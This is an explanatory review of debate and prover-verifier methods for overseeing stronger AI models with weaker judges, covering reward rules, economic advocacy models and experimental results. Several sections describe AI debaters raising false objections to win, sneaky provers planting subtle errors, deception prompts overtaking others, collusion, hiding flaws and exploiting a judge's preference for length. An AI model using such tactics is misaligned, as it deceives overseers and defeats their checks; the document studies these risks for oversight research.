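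The table below gives the rewards under four rules, depending on whether Alice's answer is correct and whether the judge accepts it. The last rule, from *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), has no critic. A "helpful" prover writes correct solutions, a "sneaky" prover writes wrong ones, and each tries to get a high score from the judge. The sneaky prover's row is about its own solution, not the helpful prover's.

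| Rule and role | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win reward, proposer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Win reward, critic | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Truth-label reward, proposer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Truth-label reward, critic | 1 for conceding, 0 for objecting | 1 for conceding, 0 for objecting | 1 for objecting, 0 for conceding | 1 for objecting, 0 for conceding |
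| Reward for a true verdict, proposer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward for a true verdict, critic | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Prover-verifier rule, helpful prover | The judge's score (high) | The judge's score (low) | −2 | −2 |
| Prover-verifier rule, sneaky prover | −2 | −2 | The judge's score (high) | The judge's score (low) |

If Bob's objection about 1900 succeeds, the judge rejects a correct answer. A win reward gives Bob 1 for this, the same as for catching a real mistake. If he concedes, the judge will almost certainly accept Alice's answer and he gets nothing. He should therefore object even with only a 5% chance of fooling the judge. In Kenton and colleagues' main debate runs, which used a win reward, the critic rarely conceded by late in training, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions.

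A truth-label reward reverses this. When Alice is right, Bob earns 1 for conceding and 0 for objecting, whatever the judge decides. But he may still keep useful doubts to himself. If he thinks there is a 40% chance that Alice is wrong, conceding earns him 0.6 on average and objecting 0.4, so he concedes and the judge never hears about the doubt. A designer could instead ask Bob for the probability that Alice is wrong, and subtract from his reward the square of the difference between his answer and the truth (1 if she is wrong, 0 if she isn't). Bob then earns the most on average by answering 40%.

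Rewarding Bob for a true verdict also gives him a reason to concede when Alice is right, as long as conceding makes the judge more likely to accept her answer. The same rule would be a bad way to reward Alice, because she would earn 1 for a wrong answer that the judge rejects. She could collect the reward every time by giving an obviously wrong answer, such as that February has 40 days. A designer who rewards the critic this way therefore needs a different rule for the proposer.

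### Answers that are right but hard to check

A truth-label reward gives the proposer no reason to explain anything, since the answer 28 earns the same reward with or without the rule about centuries. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on grade-school math problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and later its solutions became largely unintelligible.

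The researchers gave human contractors 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. The contractors could do this reliably with solutions the model wrote before the training. With later solutions they were slower and made more mistakes, especially on problems the model couldn't reliably solve. Someone who intends to check the model's work on other questions needs that work to stay readable, or "legible", as Kirchner and colleagues put it, so a judge may still be useful where labels exist.

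Their prover-verifier game uses a small model as the judge, which they call the verifier. A larger model plays both provers, and its prompt tells it which one to be. In theory, the provers' reward should meet two conditions:

1. A solution that fits the prover's role always earns more than one that doesn't. For the helpful prover, a correct solution beats any wrong one.
2. Among solutions that fit the role, the more convincing one earns more.

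The aim is a helpful prover that always gives correct solutions the verifier accepts, and a verifier that no sneaky prover can fool. Kirchner and colleagues prove that, if provers could use any mapping from problems to solutions, the prover and verifier have these properties exactly when they are in an equilibrium where the verifier commits to a strategy first and the provers respond. Real language models don't meet the proof's assumptions, so the researchers tried to approximate the equilibrium by training in rounds. In each round, they trained a new verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones, then trained a new prover against it. The next verifier also learned from that prover's solutions, including the sneaky ones.

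The reward that worked best breaks the first condition. It compares each solution's score with the average for that problem and role. A solution above the average earns the difference if it fits the role and loses the difference if it doesn't, while a solution below the average gets −1 either way. For example, a wrong solution from the helpful prover that scores 0.6 above average gets −0.6, which is better than the −1 for a correct solution that the verifier scored below average.

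The rule in the table follows both conditions but worked less well. The sneaky prover did not consistently need more training to fool later verifiers. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two provers quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to find errors. They also note that they may not have found the best settings for this rule. Still, the result suggests that a reward can follow the truth closely and leave the judge with little to learn from.

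With the better rule, the helpful prover's accuracy rose from round to round, and so did the contractors' accuracy in judging its solutions. By the end, its solutions were about as easy to check as the original model's and much more often correct. It was still less accurate than the model trained only on correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax", and think a designer might avoid some of it by letting one model solve the problem in any way and training a second to write the explanation.

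The sneaky prover also improved. Its early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones tended to have one subtle mistake, such as a sentence wrongly turned into an equation. Contractors caught fewer of these in later rounds, although the researchers caution that this part of the study had design flaws.

The verifier's size also mattered. Training went similarly with verifiers that had used between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool in later rounds, perhaps because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. If that is the reason, a developer who uses one model to judge another of similar ability may have the same problem.

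Kirchner and colleagues compare their game to consultancy because the verifier sees one solution at a time and neither prover answers the other. The game uses labels in place of the opponent in a debate.

### Knowing the truth and getting the judge to see it

Kenton and colleagues used labels in a side experiment to find out why their critic had stopped improving early in the main runs. They trained only the critic, in two versions. The first was rewarded when its own assessment of a solution matched the answer key. The second was rewarded when it convinced the judge of the true verdict, which meant defending correct solutions and attacking wrong ones.

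The first critic learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, including on problems outside its training set. The second improved only slowly. The two rewards measure different tasks, so their values can't be compared directly, but the first result makes it unlikely that the second critic failed because it couldn't recognise a wrong answer.

Kenton and colleagues did not investigate the cause. They suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have stuck too closely to its first assessment. The judging criterion may also have made the task harder. The judge had to rule on the final answer alone, and a solution with a bad step can still end in the right number, so the critic or the judge might have to solve the whole problem again to be sure.

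One response is to drop the judge and use the first critic's assessments as the reward. That would be sensible on problems like those in the answer key. On other problems, the designer would be relying on a strong model whose honesty nobody has checked, which debate was supposed to avoid. Another response is to train the judge, as Kirchner and colleagues did, instead of keeping it fixed. This also requires labels, and the trained judge may be no better than the original on subjects the labels don't cover.

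### From labelled questions to the rest

A designer who has an answer key can train on it directly, so using labels to train for honesty is valuable mainly if the honesty carries over to questions without labels. Kirchner and colleagues expect that training on a diverse set of subjects could help, but they used a single set of problems and did not test this.

Labels alone can't guarantee that a debater learns the right habit. Suppose Bob has learned, from thousands of history and arithmetic questions, to concede when Alice is right. He may have learned to say what is true, or to say what a reference book would say. Both habits earn full reward as long as the reference books are right, so training doesn't favor either one. The two habits can lead to different answers when the standard reference is mistaken or doesn't exist.

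If Bob gets a truth-label reward on arithmetic and a win reward on everything else, he may learn to concede honestly in arithmetic and to argue regardless in other subjects. A designer could test for this by withholding the labels during training for another subject that has an answer key, then using them to check whether Bob's objections were sound. A good result would be encouraging, but it would still come from a subject where people can find the answers.

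### Does training for persuasion generalise better?

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* that rewarding persuasion may be better than rewarding correctness, even when labels are available. They say that a model rewarded for correctness can succeed just by outputting the right answer, which may not help it with new questions. A model rewarded for persuasion has to find reasons, and they expect that skill to transfer.

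To test this, the researchers improved the models' instructions and left the models themselves unchanged. They started with 35 short prompts in seven families, including rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. One of the deception prompts was "You lie". Two copies of a model, each with its own prompt, read a short story and defended different answers to a question about it. A judge that had not been shown the story picked the answer that seemed correct. After each tournament, the researchers usually dropped the lower-rated half of each family and had a language model write variations on the rest. They did this for 20 generations.

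They ran the process with two objectives. Under the persuasion objective, a prompt's rating rose when its debater won. Under the truth objective, prompts worked in pairs, and a pair's rating rose when the judge chose the correct answer. They used three sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model and sets of 3, 5, 10 or 100 questions. They then measured how much less accurate the judge was on new questions than on those used to select the prompts.

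Persuasion did better on this measure in 10 of the 12 conditions, with a gap between old and new questions that was up to 13.94% smaller. The results were clearest for the smallest model, and for the largest model with few questions. The middle-sized model with 100 questions was an exception, with truth ahead by 1.61%.

Part of the smaller gap is expected. If a designer selects prompts because they led to correct verdicts on three questions, some will have done so by luck, and their accuracy will fall on new questions. Selection for winning uses no labels, so it doesn't inflate accuracy on the old questions in the same way. Accuracy on new questions matters more, and Reedi and colleagues report that prompts selected for persuasion frequently matched or exceeded those selected for truth on this measure. This result is weaker but still surprising, since the persuasion prompts were selected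 without any labels.

It is less clear that the objective made the difference. Reedi and colleagues say they changed only the objective, but the truth prompts earned ratings as cooperating pairs, while the persuasion prompts competed individually. In a pair, a good prompt can get a bad rating because its partner is poor, and the debater assigned the wrong answer can help the pair by arguing badly. The experiment therefore compares competing to win with cooperating to reach the truth. A fairer test of the objective might reward each debater individually for a correct verdict.

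In one run with the smallest model and 100 questions, the rationality prompts led the ratings for most of the 20 generations, but the deception prompts overtook them in the last two. Reedi and colleagues say their results support not rewarding persuasion alone, because doing so can encourage deception. They suggest also rewarding truth.

Kenton and colleagues saw something similar when they compared rewards from a judge with rewards from an answer key. The judge's reward fell less between training problems and new ones. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be much the same on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific to the problem, so a trick for fooling the judge would generalise very well. That can't fully explain the findings of Reedi and colleagues, who measured accuracy instead of reward, but it does mean that a small drop on new problems is not a good sign by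 itself.

### Why pay partisans at all?

Economists have a different argument for paying people by whether they win. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) considers a decision-maker who needs somebody to look for evidence on both sides of a question. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates and extends the model. Neither the effort nor the evidence can be verified later, so the decision-maker can't write a contract that depends on them, and pay has to depend on the decision.

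Suppose a council can extend a bus route, cut it, or leave it alone. It can pay for one search for evidence in favour of extending the route and another for evidence in favour of cutting it. Each search costs £100 of a consultant's time and succeeds half the time. If only one search succeeds, the council makes the change that the evidence supports. If both succeed or both fail, it leaves the route alone.

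The council could hire one consultant and promise a bonus for any change to the route. The route would change half the time whether the consultant looked for one kind of evidence or both, because the two findings cancel out if both turn up. The second search costs £100 and doesn't make the bonus more likely, so the consultant won't do it. A bonus for leaving the route alone would be worse, since the consultant could earn it by doing no work. With these numbers, no payment based only on the decision will get both searches done.

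The council can solve the problem by hiring two partisan consultants. One gets £400 if the council extends the route, and the other gets £400 if the council cuts it. Each is paid when its own search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens a quarter of the time, so each expects £100, which just covers its costs. The council gets both searches for an average of £200.

Beniers and colleagues then consider what happens if evidence can turn up early. Once the first consultant has a good case for extending the route, the second can no longer get it cut. The best result the second can hope for is that the council leaves the route alone, which pays nothing, so the second stops looking for evidence. Paying both consultants when the route is left alone would keep the second one working, but it would also sometimes reward them for doing nothing.

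A cheaper solution is to have the consultants search in turn and make the second contract depend on what the first consultant found. If the first finds evidence for extending the route, the second earns £200 for persuading the council to leave it as it is. The drawback is that either the decision takes longer or each consultant has less time to search. Debate between a proposer and a critic has a similar structure, because the critic speaks second and is rewarded for defeating the proposer's answer without having to establish another.

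*Advocates* gives a good reason to pay debaters for winning, because the reward makes them look for evidence they might otherwise not bother to find. *Partisan Advocates* extends this research to contracts that depend on the information provided as well as the decision, and finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents. But in the version that Beniers and colleagues use, nobody can forge or conceal evidence, and the decision-maker understands whatever turns up. Bob's objection about February 1900 doesn't fit these assumptions. He forges nothing, since 1900 does divide by four, but he still wins with a false conclusion because the judge doesn't know the rule.

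### Paying both debaters for honesty

If competition tempts Bob to object falsely, a designer without labels might try to make the game less competitive. Irving and colleagues pointed out that this risks collusion. For example, Alice could wrongly say that February 1900 had 29 days, Bob could confirm it, and a judge who sees no disagreement would reward both.

Economic theory offers some support for keeping debaters opposed. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) studies a decision-maker who publicly consults two parties with conflicting interests, one after the other. The first party's report sets the burden of proof that the second must meet. In equilibrium both report truthfully, and the arrangement is robust to collusion.

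*Information Revelation in Constant-Sum Games* (2024) shows that pure opposition between rivals also limits how much of their private information a third party can learn and use. For example, when two election candidates each know something about a policy's effects and care only about winning, the election can at best make efficient use of one candidate's information. This limit may matter less when both debaters are copies of one model with access to the same documents than when a designer gives them different evidence to read.

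In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski proposed a scoring rule that isn't zero-sum. The judge scores each statement as it is made, assuming nobody will refute it. A debater gets 1 point for an apparently decisive refutation of the previous statement, and 0 for conceding or saying something unconvincing. A debater whose statement has apparently been refuted loses 2 points. Points add up over the whole debate, which may end at random after any turn.

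In his example, somebody finds $100 and asks what to do with it. One debater suggests a kitten. The other replies that the person may soon have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests doughnuts for the office. The first answers that a friend would take the kitten, and that the person's coworkers are too health-conscious to eat doughnuts. The second concedes. Each debater has won 1 point and lost 2, so both finish on −1.

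The larger penalty is meant to make a liar give up. Suppose Bob can make a false objection that will convince the judge for now, but the debate has an 80% chance of continuing, and if it does, Alice will refute the objection.

- If a refuted statement cost 1 point, lying would earn Bob 1 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 on average.
- With a cost of 2 points, it earns him 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6.

Conceding earns 0, so the debater should lie under the first rule and concede under the second. Earlier lies don't change this, because the debater can't recover the points already lost. In an ordinary debate, a liar who is about to lose has an incentive to keep attacking.

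Demski also thought his rule would let designers penalise lying, if they could detect it inside a model, because both debaters are supposed to be honest. In a format that requires two different answers, one debater has to defend a worse one, so the same penalty would ruin the game.

But the penalty also discourages honest objections. Demski estimated that an objection is worth making only if it is more than twice as likely to succeed as to be refuted afterwards. Suppose Bob has a true objection with a 70% chance of convincing the judge and a 40% chance of being refuted by a convincing but false reply. It earns him 0.7 − 2 × 0.4 = −0.1 on average, so he does better by keeping quiet about a real mistake. If every argument has some convincing reply, true or false, honesty is only one of several possible equilibria.

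Each successful refutation also lowers the pair's combined score by a point, because one debater gains 1 and the other loses 2. Both debaters in the kitten example would have done better if the second had accepted the kitten immediately. Two debaters who expected challenges from each other could start conceding without argument, and this would be hard to detect because honest debaters also concede immediately when the first answer is good. Early concessions would also give debaters little training in answering dishonest objections.

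Vojtěch Kovařík, whose argument Demski quotes, thought debate should stay fully adversarial. He was mainly concerned about penalising both debaters when a debate ends inconclusively. Suppose Bob has an even chance of winning and notices a fatal flaw in Alice's answer that is hard to explain. If he points it out, he has a 10% chance of confusing the judge. If the judge isn't confused, Bob's chance of winning rises to 55%. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1.

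| | Bob wins | Alice wins | Judge confused | Bob's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob says nothing | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 |
| Bob points out the flaw, and confusion counts as a draw | 49.5% | 40.5% | 10% | +0.09 |
| Bob points out the flaw, and confusion counts as a loss for both | 49.5% | 40.5% | 10% | −0.01 |

The penalty was meant to encourage clear debates, but it gives Bob a reason to hide a fatal flaw. More generally, Kovařík warned that if the debaters' total reward can change, they may have to chobetween exposing an opponent's mistakes and protecting that total. He suggested checking any proposed rule by imagining the debaters as greedy and extremely clever people and looking for conflicts of interest.

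The calculation above doesn't apply directly to Demski's rule, which doesn't penalise both sides for confusion, but the kitten example shows that the general warning still applies. After a discussion in the comments, Demski added a note conceding that he hadn't given much of an argument for preferring non-zero-sum scoring. If a liar can always find another convincing reply, the judge can't tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one under any of these rules.

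### Scores instead of wins

A smaller change is to keep the debaters opposed but score the result by degree instead of as a win or loss. Kenton and colleagues did this by rewarding each debater with its share of the judge's votes. The two rewards add up to 1 instead of 0, but this doesn't affect the equilibria. Reedi and colleagues scored their persuasion matches by the probability the judge model assigned to each verdict, and added the scores over four debates in which the prompts swapped sides and speaking order.

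Grading the reward makes training less noisy, but it can increase the reward for false objections. Suppose each of eight votes has a 10% chance of going against Alice's correct answer, and Bob's quibble raises this to 30%. If Bob is rewarded only when he wins at least five votes, the quibble raises his average reward from almost nothing to about 0.06. If his reward is his share of the votes, the quibble raises the average from 0.10 to 0.30, even though it has made the judge only slightly less sure of the correct answer.

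On the other hand, graded scoring discourages the desperate gambles that a reward for winning encourages. Which effect matters more probably depends on whether it is easier to make the judge unsure or to fool the judge completely. Either way, the score measures the judge's confidence, so a judge who is confidently wrong will give a false answer a high score.

Designers can also allow draws, and Kovařík's argument supports doing so rather than punishing both sides. Kenton and colleagues tried allowing draws in preliminary experiments and found it did no better than training the proposer with a judge and no critic.

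### Penalties for bad objections

A designer might leave the win reward in place and fine the critic for spurious objections. Without labels, though, the designer can only fine objections that the judge rejects. Suppose Bob gets 1 if his objection succeeds, 0 if he concedes, and −c if he objects and the judge sides with Alice anyway. If the objection has a chance f of succeeding, it earns him this on average:

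f − c × (1 − f)

This is positive when f is greater than c / (1 + c). With a fine of 1, Bob objects only when he has a better than even chance of winning. That would stop the 5% gamble about February 1900 if the judge knows the rule for centuries. But the fine discourages any objection that is unlikely to persuade the judge, even a true one. Bob would keep quiet about a real mistake that he has a 40% chance of explaining successfully, and would still raise a false objection that has a 60% chance of fooling the judge.

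Who receives the money also matters. If Alice gets what Bob loses, the game stays zero-sum, but she can profit from provoking bad objections, for example by writing a correct solution that looks wrong. If nobody gets it, the total reward can change, and Kovařík's warning applies.

Some penalties don't require anyone to decide whether an objection is right. Kenton and colleagues reduced the critic's reward in proportion to how far it ran over a word limit, because longer critiques had been winning by exploiting the judge's preference for length. The penalty removes this way of persuading the judge, but it also leaves less room to explain a subtle mistake, a drawback the researchers acknowledge.

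A designer with a few experts could use them for spot checks. Suppose they examine one objection in 50 and fine Bob only if they find it false. A false objection with a 30% chance of success is then not worthwhile if the fine is more than 15 (0.3 × 50). Such large, rare fines would make the training signal very uneven. The experts would also have to recognise false objections, and a critic that could predict which subjects they could check might raise false objections only on the others.

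## Do correct debaters win more often in tests without training?

Before training any debaters, researchers can check whether judges tend to side with the truth. They have existing models argue for true and false answers and count how often each kind of answer wins. A model trained to win might still find more persuasive lies than these models do.

### What honesty earns

Suppose a mechanic tells drivers whether their brakes need replacing. He is right 90% of the time and the drivers always believe him, so their judgments are also right 90% of the time. But they would also believe him if he lied, so their trust gives him no reason to be honest.

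*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) objects to evaluating oversight by judge accuracy alone. It describes a method called OpenTrust, in which an AI system chooses an answer and the judge always accepts it. In the paper's test on a sample of grade-school maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose which answer to defend, and it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore look very accurate while providing no oversight.

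The honest win rate, or how often the true answer wins when the debaters disagree, is more informative. Honesty is the better strategy if this rate is above 50%. When researchers assign the two sides, judge accuracy equals the honest win rate, because the judge is right exactly when the honest debater wins. The two measures can differ when debaters choose their own answers. Consultancy has no honest win rate in this sense, because the consultant has no opponent.

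Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose a measure that works for both debate and consultancy, which they call the agent score difference (ASD):

ASD = log p_true − log p_false

Here p_true is the probability the judge gives the true answer after an AI system has argued for it, and p_false is the probability the judge gives the false answer after the same system has argued for that. If p_true is 0.8 and p_false is 0.6, the ASD is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29. The probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations. An ASD of zero means the system is equally convincing whether it argues for the true answer or the false one, and a negative ASD means it is more convincing when it argues for the false one.

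When two copies of a model debate and speak simultaneously, the judge reads the same transcript whichever copy is being scored, so p_false is 1 − p_true. The table compares invented cases. The values in the fourth column hold if the researcher assigns the true and false answers equally often.

| | p_true | p_false | Judge's average confidence in the truth | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge believes everything | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% | 0 |
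| Consultancy | 0.8 | 0.6 | 60% | 0.29 |
| Debate, weak evidence | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.41 |
| Debate, strong evidence | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% | 1.39 |

The second and third rows have the same average confidence but different ASDs, because logarithms give more weight to differences between small probabilities. For their experiments, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend a squared-error score instead, since a logarithm becomes infinite when the judge gives an answer zero probability. With the squared-error score, the ASD is twice the difference between p_true and p_false, so both rows get 0.4. It also rises and falls with the judge's average confidence in the truth, provided the researcher assigns the sides evenly. Accuracy is therefore a reasonable guide to the value of honesty in experiments with assigned sides, and is most misleading when the model picks its own answer.

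Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 maths problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models as debaters, some of which had a calculator. Debate gave the largest advantage to honesty. Giving the judge a single argument did no better than letting it answer alone, and consultancy, in which the judge could ask questions, did worse than either. The researchers suspect that talking to the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. The demonstration was small and used only one judge, and the researchers assumed that models told to argue honestly or dishonestly behave much like models that are honest or dishonest.

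### When the judge cannot see the text

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo had the full story and defended different answers for three rounds. They could quote from the story, and software marked each quotation that matched the text. The table gives the judges' accuracy.

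| | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Since the researchers assigned the sides, the last column is also the honest win rate. In consultancy, half the consultants were right and half were wrong, so an accuracy of 54% means that the AI judge sided with the correct ones only 8 percentage points more often than with the wrong ones. A consultant rewarded for winning would therefore have gained little by being right. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* attributes this small gap to the judge believing the consultant about 90% of the time.

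Khan and colleagues then held a tournament among 20 debaters built from four models. They gave each debater two Elo ratings, on the scale used for chess players, one for arguing the correct answer and one for arguing the wrong answer. If the first rating is higher by g points, the honest copy's chance of beating the dishonest one is

1 / (1 + 10^(−g/400))

A gap of 100 points gives the honest copy a 64% chance of winning, and a gap of 200 gives it 76%. All the models were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, and the gap was wider for debaters that were more persuasive overall. Some debaters became more persuasive by writing several arguments and using the one that another model predicted the judge would like best. This selection didn't use truth labels, but the judge still became more accurate.

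More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. This may be partly because the judge was gullible, but it is also what one would expect when no opponent is there to expose a more convincing lie.

These results depend heavily on the marked quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a dishonest debater could make up a different story, and a judge who hadn't read the original couldn't tell. Even with quotations, the human judges erred most often because the correct debater argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotes. Better debaters might therefore have raised the honest win rate above 88%.

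### When the judge can see everything

When a judge cannot read a story, debaters can supply the missing facts by quoting it. But in many of the cases debate was invented for, the judge has all the facts and can't work out what follows from them. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested both situations with nine sets of questions, covering hidden passages, mathematics, logic, science and images. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated before weaker judges or, in one case, a copy of itself.

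Debate gave more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every kind of task. But consultancy with assigned sides is easy to beat, since half the time the judge hears only the wrong side. Kenton and colleagues also compared debate with letting the judge answer alone. When the passage was hidden from the judge, debate was more accurate for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, although letting the judge read the passage was more accurate still.

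When nothing was hidden from the judge, the results were mixed. On the text questions, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly and had no clear effect on Gemini 1.0 Pro. Gemma 7B did better answering alone, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself. Debaters often still had an advantage when arguing for the truth, but this advantage grew with persuasiveness only on the tasks that hid the passage from the judge.

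The difference makes sense if refutations work by giving the judge something to check. A marked quotation can settle a dispute about a story even if the judge is not very clever. A correct objection to a step in a proof only helps a judge who can follow that step, and that judge might have been able to solve the problem alone.

### Letting the debater choose its side

A model trained by debate would normally choose its own answer, so Kenton and colleagues also studied "open debate", in which one debater argues for the answer the model gives when asked directly and its opponent takes the other side. The model's direct answer was correct 88% of the time on hidden-passage questions, 84% on the other text questions and 71% on questions with images.

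They compared this with open consultancy, in which the model argues for its own answer without an opponent. The judge was about equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. Yet on hidden-passage questions, open consultancy produced more accurate verdicts than open debate, because the consultant was usually right. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore have picked consultancy, even though it gave the model less reason to be honest.

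In open debate, judges were much better at noticing when the first debater was wrong, but they also rejected somewhat more of its correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the first effect more important for training. For this comparison, they reused debates with assigned sides, selecting those in which the debater's side matched the model's direct answer. The comparison is therefore limited, because no model was choosing a side in order to win.

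In 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues, models often switched to the side they expected the judge to favour. Having an opponent did not reliably discourage this. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, but OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o switched more often in debate. The experiments can't show whether switching helped the models win, because the researchers told the actual judge to be objective rather than play the part they had described to the debaters.

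### Arguing for what one believes

The same experiments tested another version of the idea that lying is hard. The questions had no correct answers, so Carro and colleagues treated a debater as lying when it argued against its own opinion. To identify a model's opinion, they asked it each question five times and took the most common answer, then asked again in different words. They dropped any question on which a model's opinion changed, which removed just over half of the original 300.

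Each of the four models then debated the other three, taking both sides. All four had higher Elo ratings, and more success as consultants, when they defended their own opinions. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the central claim behind debate.

Agreement with the judge could also account for much of the advantage debaters had when defending their own opinions, since the judge usually chose the same side of a question whoever was debating. For example, one question was whether a student taking an online exam should look up answers on the internet. Most language models, including the judge, would probably say no, so a debater arguing for "no" would be defending both its own opinion and the judge's. To separate the effect of the debater's opinion from that of the judge's, researchers would need questions on which the two disagree.

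The second speaker's advantage in these experiments is easier to interpret because it can't come from the debater's opinions alone. But Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between debates where the models took turns and debates where they spoke simultaneously. This might be because their questions had correct answers or because their judges were different. An advantage for the second speaker could also leave average accuracy unchanged if the honest debater speaks second half the time, since it would help honest and dishonest debaters equally.

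### When does a critic help?

Assigning sides also creates a problem for the critic, which has to argue for something false when the proposer is right. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the proposer wrote its own solution, the critic could agree or disagree, and the judge then decided whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the study also tested a proposer that defended its solution without a critic.

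The tests used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require working out a rule from examples of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid. In each test, a stronger model acted as proposer and critic, and a weaker one acted as judge. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed solution.

Accuracy would have favoured a judge who simply accepts everything when most solutions are correct, so Elasky and colleagues used a score called macro-F1. For each verdict, "correct" and "incorrect", it computes

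F1 = 2 × (solutions rightly given that verdict) / (solutions given that verdict + solutions that deserved it)

and then averages the two results. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge accepts all of them, the judge is 70% accurate. Its F1 is 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

The table shows how much this score changed when a critic took part. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the solution itself, according to a review of its written reasoning.

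| Debaters, then judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B, Qwen3.5 35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss 120B, gpt-oss 20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
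| Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The last two changes could easily be due to chance. Elasky and colleagues found two differences between these pairs and the three that improved. In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. For example, a critic might give an input on which the program would fail, and the judge would work through it. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic said instead of checking it.

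The judge needed a critic that could spot mistakes the judge would have missed. It was not enough for the critic to be better at checking solutions than at producing them, which was true of the stronger model in all five pairs.

In the three successful pairs, judges accepted wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 points, and rejected correct ones about as often as before. A proposer rewarded for acceptance would therefore have gained more by being right than it did without a critic. Claude Opus 4.5 differed somewhat from the other judges. It had been too reluctant to accept solutions, and the largest change in its verdicts was that it accepted more correct ones.

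Judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first statement gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases, so further argument made almost no difference. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant did not improve results as much as debate did, so the improvement there did not come just from using more computing power.

The two conditions plausibly explain the pattern, but with only five pairs, they might not predict the next one. The benefit also depended on the instructions. Giving the first pair's judge a simpler prompt reduced its improvement from 14.0 to 7.3 points, mainly because the judge did better without a critic under that prompt. Elasky and colleagues also left their critics free to agree and didn't reward them for winning. A critic rewarded for winning may object to correct solutions too, as the one in Kenton's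 2026 training runs did.

### People and AI models as judges

In 2026, Carro and colleagues compared human and AI judges on the same debates, with Claude Opus 4.5 playing both debaters. They recruited 507 people and chose ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. They first asked what each person believed about the subject in general, so that about half the judges in each group started with a false belief. Each person then chose between two specific statements, read or took part in one session, and chose again.

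In the main debate group, the share of people choosing the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy group, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. The comparison is somewhat biased towards debate because the debate group started below 50%, so it would have improved even if people had changed their answers at random. But random changes would not have taken it past 50%, and they would not have improved the consultancy group.

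Two other groups read debates before discussing them. Their accuracy after reading was 63.0% and 54.3%, so the average honest win rate across the three groups was about 58%. That is high enough to make honesty the better strategy, but much lower than the 88% Khan and colleagues found when debaters could quote from a hidden story. A somewhat better liar could bring the rate below 50%.

Most of the AI judges chose the true statement far more often than the people did, but debate usually didn't help the AI judges. The table compares these results with those of Khan and colleagues. In every row, one side had to defend the truth, so the last column is the honest win rate.

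| Judge | True answer chosen before debate | True answer chosen after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues: AI, story hidden | 48% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues: people, story hidden | 60% | 88% |
| Carro and colleagues: people, main group | 41% | 58% |
| Carro and colleagues: GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Carro and colleagues: Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Carro and colleagues: Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% |
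| Carro and colleagues: Claude Sonnet 4, given a false belief | 13% | 8% |

In Khan and colleagues' results, "before" means the accuracy of judges who answered without help. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 in the fifth row may be due to chance.

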